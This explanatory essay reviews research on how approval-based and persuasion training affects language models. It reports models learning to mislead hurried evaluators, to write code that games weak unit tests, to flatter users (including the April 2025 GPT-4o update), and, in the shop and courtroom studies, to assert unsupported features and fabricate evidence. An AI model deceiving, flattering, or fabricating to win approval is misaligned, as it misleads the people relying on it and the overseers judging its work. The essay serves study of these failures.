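After pretraining, a model can argue for almost anything, and training on human ratings then shapes which of its abilities it uses by default. People may approve of a reply because it is correct or clear, or because it agrees with them, and training strengthens whatever traits correlate with approval.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

Suppose a model writes 12 replies to a question and a scorer picks the one it ranks highest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Any other quality of the replies changes on average by

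r × 1.63 standard deviations

where r is the correlation between that quality and the score. The correlations below are invented, to show what happens when a scorer responds strongly to how convincing a reply sounds and hardly at all to whether it is accurate.

| Quality | r | Average change, best of 12 | Average change, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding convincing | 0.6 | +0.98 | +1.50 |
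| Accuracy, if slightly linked to the score | 0.1 | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Accuracy, if slightly at odds with the score | −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

If the scorer chooses among 12 replies, the chosen one would typically sound more convincing than about 84% of what the model writes. It would be more accurate than about 56% of replies in one case and 44% in the other. Persuasiveness can therefore improve six times as fast as accuracy even if the scorer doesn't favor errors. Stronger selection makes both changes larger but leaves their ratio the same.

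The calculation assumes that the 12 replies are independent and that r is the same among the best replies as among the worst. The second assumption is doubtful, because most people can tell gibberish from a competent answer but may be unable to tell which of ten competent answers is correct. The exact sizes also don't carry over to reinforcement learning, because it changes the model itself.

### Getting people to approve wrong answers

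Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks where they knew the correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest unit tests, because people in a pilot mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

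The team then hired 35 people to judge the answers and ten students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
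|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

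Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. An argument might begin in favor of one option and end in favor of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and contained more believable invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the students wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was correct more often and its errors misled people far less often.

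In 2025, researchers who had planned to build on this experiment found two serious faults in the code for its reading task. The reward model was never given the passage, so it couldn't check whether an argument was true. The model being trained was given only the beginning. The researchers used GPT-4o to check these shortened passages, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking enough information to answer the question.

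A model in that position can only guess and learn to argue for its guess, because it can't learn to answer correctly. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose above 70%, where guessing gets 50%. When they again omitted or shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50% and no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or the prompts.

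The critics reran only one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and did so without human evaluators. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but did not repeat the training.

The original team replied that it had limited the reward model deliberately. People with little time can't read a long passage for every answer they rate, so the reward model represented a judge who hasn't read it. The team also pointed out that it had never rewarded the language model for deceiving people, and that developers with less computing power often have to shorten texts.

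Given the critique, the experiment is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, but it is still useful evidence about what happens when the judge can't see the facts. The human evaluators had the passage but were in a hurry, and they still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers, so what worked on a reward model without the passage also worked on them.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

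A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy when the user is wrong or needs criticism. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found it in many commercial chatbots. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sharma's team also found that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic replies.

The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting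 sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

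This happened unintentionally in a real product, which makes it more worrying than a laboratory result. But it is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The judgments covered 41,783 examples from three datasets in which people chose between replies.

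In the Chatbot Arena votes, people preferred the more agreeable reply 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a collection of choices by annotators in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user's claim was valid, so much of it may be harmless.

Training can turn a small preference into a strong habit, though. Leaving out ties, the Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which in the usual formula for reward models means a lead of 0.36 points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the ideal case, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In that case, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by

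e^(0.36 ÷ β)

where β is the developer's brake on drift from the starting model. Suppose a model agrees with users half the time, and its replies are otherwise equally good. With β at 1, it would agree 59% of the time after training. With β at 0.1, it would agree 97% of the time. Real training falls short of this ideal, and some of the 0.36 points probably reflect users who were right.

### Whether approval is where flattery comes from

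If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise sharply at that stage. Yang and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks, using three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

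Yang and colleagues point out that many of the fine-tuning examples came from larger models that had been through preference training. A small model that copies their answers may also copy their flattery, so human approval could still be an indirect cause of it.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the preference stage. But most of the preferences used at that stage did not come from people. For about half the pairs, the developers treated a large model's reply as better than a small model's, and for nearly all the others they used a GPT model as the judge. So neither result for OLMo 3 is a direct test of what human approval does.

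The benchmarks also measure different things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that SycEval, one of the three that Yang and colleagues used, varies the timing and strength of the user's objection together. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of giving way in 13 versions of open models. Even models that had only been pretrained moved towards a wrong answer suggested alongside the question, and they moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Next-word prediction should teach this, because a document that quotes a professor's answer usually goes on to treat it as correct.

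By contrast, when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every model with further training backed down more often. This could explain some of the disagreement over where sycophancy comes from, although it doesn't show which part of the later training is responsible. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that the responsible stage differs between model families. In most, the response to a stated opinion was more than half formed by the end of supervised fine-tuning, but in some it formed during preference training or later.

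Preference training can also make advice better. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 7B gave advice that missed what the user was trying to achieve. The rate was 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.6% after preference training. For messages that combined distress with a practical constraint, supervised fine-tuning had not changed the rate, but preference training reduced it from 52.3% to 13.8%.

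In current products, sycophancy depends a good deal on the subject. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A chatbot can check little of what a user says about a marriage, and even less of what a user believes about the afterlife.

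### What people think of an assistant that disagrees

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, a second to be mildly sycophantic, and a third to be strongly sycophantic. A fourth version had no special instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a test of general knowledge.

The versions differed much more when a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The accurate version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

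In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the version without instructions. People also found the accurate version less respectful and trustworthy. A developer who chose between these two on ratings alone would pick the version without instructions, which gives up correct answers more easily.

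However, the strongly sycophantic version did not get significantly better ratings than the version without instructions. People may penalize disagreement without rewarding extra flattery. The accurate version may also have lost points for its tone, because the instructions changed its manner as well as its willingness to disagree. The researchers measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

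The better-liked versions also weren't clearly better at changing minds. People changed their stated opinion in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Training a model on changed minds would therefore differ from training it on approval. Nor did the better-liked versions help people more in a second experiment, where 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had given the feedback.

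### The shop assistant that stopped reporting what it knew

*Machine Bullshit* tests how a chatbot's accuracy changes as it learns to satisfy customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot, based on Llama 3 8B, has a table of each product's features, while the customer sees only the prices. A customer might ask for an 8K television when the table lists the cheapest one as having 8K, lists it as not having 8K, or leaves the entry blank. The researchers recorded how often the chatbot said that the cheapest product had the feature.

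| What the table showed | Chatbot said "yes" before training | Chatbot said "yes" after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbot might have become confused about the products, or it might have stopped reporting what it had read. To find out, the researchers also gave it multiple-choice questions about the features and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Their index of indifference to truth is

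1 − |correlation between the model's probability that a statement is true and whether it claims the statement is true|

The index is 0 if the claims follow the probabilities exactly and 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because its claims would follow the probabilities in reverse. After training, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model could still tell which features a product had almost as well as before, but its claims depended less on that information. This is close to Frankfurt's indifference to how things are.

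The shop test rewarded exaggeration unusually strongly, because customers are happiest when the cheapest product has everything they want. In a broader test with 100 kinds of AI assistant, the same training raised the rates of four kinds of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percentage points.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained these models on ratings from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer. The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot learns from a judge that can't check its claims, but real shoppers might be more suspicious.

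### Ratings given after the outcome

Customers who rate a chatbot's advice as soon as they get it have to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can raise its rating by raising their hopes. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues instead had a simulated customer make a decision, then simulated the outcome, and only then asked for a rating. A customer who needed 8K resolution would find out that the new television didn't have it before rating the advice.

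Even if the simulated outcome is imperfect, the chatbot can't get a better rating by exaggerating, as long as the outcome depends on the product and not on what the chatbot said about it. This would stop working if the simulation took its facts from the chatbot's claims.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training by recruiting 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. They scored each decision for how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was £800 scored 0.8.

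| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the decision served the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after getting advice, real people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well people's decisions served them for the other chatbot but not for this one, so they were a poor measure of helpfulness once a model had learned to please.

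This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, at least in a shop where each product has eight features and the outcome is clear. The consequences of advice about a career or a divorce are much harder to simulate. Also, people who bought nothing didn't learn any more about the products, so they couldn't mark down a chatbot that had wrongly put them off a good one.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

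Developers get ratings mainly from paid annotators and from users. Annotators have to guess what the user wanted, but they have less reason to enjoy being agreed with, and a developer can pay them to look things up. Users know what they wanted and may eventually learn whether the advice worked, but they usually press thumbs-up long before that, and the reply has flattered their own opinions and feelings.

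Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined choices that suggest this difference matters. When a user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's users favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Paid crowdworkers in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, favoured it by 3.4 points, and the annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena's users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers.

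Paid annotators also favour agreement. Across all subjects, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers favoured it slightly more than Chatbot Arena's users did. The collections also contain different questions and replies, which may explain part of the difference.

The critics of the experiment by Wen and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that training on users' own feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt how far standard training on annotators' ratings does the same. In their rerun, accuracy rose with a reward model based on general preferences once that model was given the passage, which suggests that users' votes can be good enough for some purposes.

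Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points. The effect is modest, given that the values were chosen to produce it, but a developer with good intentions could easily write such instructions.

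### When approval tracks accuracy

Approval favours accuracy when raters are likely enough to notice a false claim. Suppose a chatbot doesn't know whether a television has 8K resolution. If it admits this, 40% of customers approve. If it falsely says yes, 90% of the customers who don't notice approve, and none of those who do. With c as the share who notice, the false answer wins more approval if

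0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.4

which is true whenever c is below about 56%. These numbers are invented, but the threshold explains why similar methods of training can have opposite effects. InstructGPT's labellers could compare a summary with its source, and training on their choices reduced invented claims. Customers in the simulated shop couldn't see the table of features, so false answers paid off until the ratings came after the purchase.

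A developer can raise c by giving raters the source, more time or a tool that checks quotations, or by waiting for the outcome. c is likely to be low when the evidence is missing, when the consequences come much later, or when the rater already believes the false claim.

The threshold can also move as models improve. Early chatbots made many mistakes that anyone could spot, so ordinary approval was enough to remove them. The mistakes that remain are the ones raters tend to miss, so c is lower even if raters are as careful as before. A training method that made a weak model more accurate may therefore do less for a strong one, unless raters get better ways to check its work.

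## What training for persuasion selects

The experiment by Naveed and Fain suggests that training a chatbot to please people doesn't necessarily make it better at changing their minds. A developer who wants a persuasive model can instead measure how far people's opinions move and use that as the training signal.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this on a very large scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025.

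### Arguing with 42,000 people

The study consists of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. In each, British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people joined more than one, so 42,357 individuals took part. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the best of their time but are now several generations old.

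Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They had to exchange at least two turns with the model and could exchange up to ten. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although they could have left earlier for the same pay. As in the study of single messages, a model's effect is the difference from a control group, which here had no persuasive conversation.

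For each conversation, the model's prompt contained one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could. The others were to supply facts and evidence, to ask about the person's views before arguing (known as deep canvassing), to tell stories, to point out that similar people agree, to connect the policy with the person's moral values, to borrow techniques from parliamentary debate, or to pick freely from all of these.

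The team also tried two kinds of persuasion post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. For the other method, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be given the conversation so far. At every turn of a new conversation, the reward model picked the draft it rated most persuasive from at least 12. At Barnes's price of $3.33 a conversation, collecting that many conversations would cost about $190,000, or about 0.2% of the $100 million in the essay's example.

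### What made models more persuasive

Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved people by 2.94 points more. A text by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.60. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the team had fine-tuned identically, but only 0.32 among models with their developers' own post-training, and that last estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no gain.

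Post-training could matter more than size. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing would add 3.19 points. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training methods, so outsiders can't tell which change made GPT-4o more persuasive or whether the company intended it.

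The reward model increased the open models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from 7.3 points without it. According to the study's preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), it raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. That made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

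Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, about 0.63 points on top of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies. If all 12 drafts are nearly the same, choosing among them makes little difference.

Personalisation made little difference. The team gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

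### Packing in the facts

The prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the plain request to be persuasive. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than the plain request. The researchers caution that these techniques may still work well for human campaigners, since people may find a machine's interest in their feelings less convincing.

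To find out why facts helped, the team counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. This includes claims such as that a city's rents rose by 8% last year, but not value judgments such as that everyone deserves a decent home. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among the developers' own models.

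Models also use information to persuade when nobody has asked them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models and found that they used persuasive techniques in nearly all everyday conversations, mostly appeals to logic or numbers. Training for persuasion may therefore mostly strengthen an existing tendency.

But the number of claims can't explain the whole gain. The reward model added an average of 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. It probably also selected for something else, such as choosing facts that answered the person's last objection.

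The prompts also don't isolate the effect of information density, because asking for evidence changes the tone and content of a conversation as well as the number of claims. Limiting how much a model can write comes closer to isolating it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that limit reduced the AI's persuasiveness to the level of human experts.

### The cost in accuracy

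Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

That share fell when models tried to supply more facts. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The information prompt therefore produced roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with at most 8 and 2 with other prompts.

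The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive settings. These moved people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. They averaged 22.5 claims each, compared with 5.6 across the study. About 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

Not everything that changed persuasiveness had the same effect on accuracy:

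| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining computing, open models | +1.83 | Higher |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

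Larger open models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a more persuasive model isn't always less accurate. Accuracy falls when models are trained or prompted to persuade without regard to truth, probably because they run out of well-known facts. A model arguing for public ownership of the railways can easily recall three solid facts, but the twentieth will be more obscure. Models often guess when they could admit ignorance, and rewarding them for changing people's opinions doesn't discourage wrong guesses that nobody notices.

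### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

Making a model more truthful would make it less persuasive if people changed their minds because of the false claims. But if the false claims are only a by-product of making many claims, a developer could remove them with little loss of persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. The model made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions in the study, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that the false claims are a by-product.

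The fabrication test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to +0.3 points for the effect on persuasion. That rules out a large gain in persuasion from a small increase in inaccurate claims, but it is little evidence about a model that lies freely and well. Many of the inaccurate claims may also have been ordinary errors, such as a wrong year, that did not strengthen the argument. A false claim invented to answer a particular objection might be more persuasive.

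Accurate facts can also mislead if the model presents only those that support its case. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what happens when people know this in advance. The study used the same information prompt with a much newer model, GPT-5.6, which talked to 1,500 British adults about 60 of the issues on which people had been easiest to persuade. The model made 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the average in the earlier study.

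One group got no warning, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a warning, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label made no difference, probably because 98% of the people who didn't see it also knew they were talking to a chatbot.

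The rough test for separating rational persuasion from manipulation is whether people keep a belief once they know how the writer chose the material. About half of the effect passes this test. The other half isn't necessarily manipulation, because people who know that a chatbot is arguing for one side should give its evidence less weight, and some may have resisted simply because they disliked being a target.

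### When imitation worked and preferences did not

Dalmiere and colleagues reported nearly the opposite pattern in October 2026. In their experiment, supervised fine-tuning made a model more persuasive, while further training on preferences added almost nothing.

They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from a persuasion dataset that Anthropic released in 2024. Finally, they used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two texts without a separate reward model. Both texts argued for the same claim, and the better one was the one that had changed people's views more. For comparison, other participants read neutral texts or texts by GPT-4.

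| Text | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 0.103 |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning on arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after preference optimisation as well | 0.185 |

Supervised fine-tuning had an effect of d = 0.30, and preference optimisation added 0.03. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

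The two studies disagree less than these results suggest, because their models had different starting points. The open models in the *Science* study had already learned to hold a conversation from 100,000 general examples and were prompted to persuade, so they had little to gain from more examples of competent argument. Dalmiere's team compared its fine-tuned model with one that had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website, so part of the improvement may be a return to normal argument.

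Imitation and reward modelling also used different examples. A conversation can change someone's opinion a lot because the model argued well or because the person was easy to persuade. The 9,000 conversations with the largest changes will include plenty of both, so a model that imitates them learns from lucky conversations as much as from skilful ones. A reward model can average out some of that luck, because it learns from people whose opinions changed a lot and people whose opinions didn't.

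Preference optimisation had less to learn from than the reward model did. Dalmiere and colleagues built their preference pairs from the arguments they had used for supervised fine-tuning, and they suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from them. The *Science* study's reward model had tens of thousands of conversations to learn from and scored new drafts for each person at every turn, whereas the preference-optimised model wrote a single text.

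The result doesn't rule out a real benefit from preference optimisation. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval around d = 0.03 runs from about −0.18 to 0.24, and the upper end is about four fifths of the gain from supervised fine-tuning.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, although the researchers told it to persuade and gave it each reader's profile. In the earlier study of single messages, GPT-4-Turbo clearly persuaded readers. The texts, issues or measure in this study may have masked effects that other experiments detect. The researchers also didn't preregister their plan. Their study is good evidence that imitation can improve a poor persuader, but weak evidence that training on preferences can't.

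### Training against simulated readers

Both studies measured people's opinions. Researchers who use reinforcement learning for persuasion usually avoid that expense by having another language model play the reader.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, base their version on a theory from economics called Bayesian persuasion. It describes how someone can influence a perfectly rational listener without lying, by controlling what the listener finds out. Suppose that 30% of a dealer's used cars are sound, and that buyers want at least a 50% chance of getting a sound one. Without any inspection, nobody buys. With a perfect inspection, the dealer sells the 30% that pass. But the dealer could openly choose a lenient inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven of the faulty ones. Then

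share that passes = 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

chance that a car that passes is sound = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

Buyers who know exactly how lenient the inspection is will still buy, and the dealer sells twice as many cars as with a perfect inspection.

Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to argue for claims, using about 2,700 examples. A simulated reader reported its position on a seven-point scale, from strong opposition to strong support, and the model was rewarded for how far the reader moved. After three rounds of argument, the model moved the simulated reader used in training by 0.38 points, up from 0.21 before training. That is close to the 0.44 points of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training, but far below the 1.27 of DeepSeek-R1.

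The trained model also did better against two readers not used in its training. Its effect rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points on a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.87 on a Qwen model, so it had learned something more general than the weaknesses of one reader. The reward did not depend on whether its arguments were true.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models with about 8 billion parameters wrote competing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who chose between two texts, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the winning texts. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

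With that version, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For one watch, the untrained model's pitch didn't mention what the case was made of, while the trained model's pitch called it silicone, which the product description never mentions. In posts about the news, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

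El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen's posts, but most of the absolute increases are small. Their results also fit the idea that falsehood is often a by-product of the training. Simpler training on winning texts raised Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the pitches won only 50.08% of the time, which is no real gain. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

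### When the true evidence runs out

The strongest evidence against the by-product explanation comes from simulated trials. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and argued from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict after each of three speeches. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

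The researchers trained two prosecutors, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, they raised a stubborn juror's probability, which began at 0.1, by 0.49 and 0.37. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also pressured the juror more, for example by urging it to update its belief.

Speeches that contained fabrications were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of each case. Logical argument was too, but the reward did not favour it over fabrication. However, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers did not adjust for the total number of claims, so the fabrications may have helped only by adding more claims.

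The two studies are consistent if persuasion depends on having many relevant claims to make. A model arguing about housing policy can draw on thousands of true facts, so telling it to invent some adds little. A prosecutor with little evidence soon runs out of true claims and can continue only by inventing more. On this view, false claims help to persuade when true ones are scarce, and are otherwise a by-product of trying to persuade. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how much true evidence the same model is given.

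The strength of the training may also matter. The *Science* study's reward model only chose among drafts, while reinforcement learning can make a model's rare behavior common.

Extra training made the prosecutors almost perfect at identifying invented evidence, but they used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half in both models, but the effect on the juror then grew by only about 27%, compared with 76% or more when training rewarded only the verdict. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave a better balance between honesty and persuasiveness. A model can therefore learn to persuade honestly, but not from a reward for changing beliefs alone.

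### What simulated readers cannot show

A simulated reader works like a reward model that outputs words. It shows how a language model's answers change. People may react differently because, unlike the simulated reader, they can get bored, look something up or ask a friend who knows the subject.

The choice of simulated reader can also matter more than the skill of the persuader. In Cheng and You's experiment, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved the Mistral reader by 1.34 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, moved the Llama reader by 1.27. If two simulated readers differ this much, we can't infer from either how many points a real person would move.

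El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. But these people only indicated which pitch would make them likelier to buy, so the result concerns perceived persuasiveness. Nobody bought anything, so the study didn't test whether buyers would trust the seller again after receiving a product that didn't match the pitch, such as a watch case that wasn't silicone.

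Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations. The reviewers mostly found that the simulated reader changed its position in a sensible direction and by a sensible amount. This makes the simulated reader believable, but it doesn't show that the reviewers would have changed their own minds.

Simulations are better evidence about what the persuader learns than about how people would respond. The prosecutor's six fabrications are in the text whether or not a human juror would believe them. A company that trains a sales assistant is likely to use simulated readers, because they are much cheaper than people. Its customers would then get whatever claims had persuaded the simulated readers.

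## Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Aristotle thought that the truth was generally easier to prove. If he was right, rewarding a model for changing minds will tend to make it more accurate too, because accurate arguments will usually be more persuasive. Otherwise, the reward can make the model less accurate, as happened when training for persuasion lowered the share of models' claims that were true.

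True claims can also support a false conclusion, as in the investment fund's advertisement, so it matters both whether a model's claims are true and whether the position it defends is true.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

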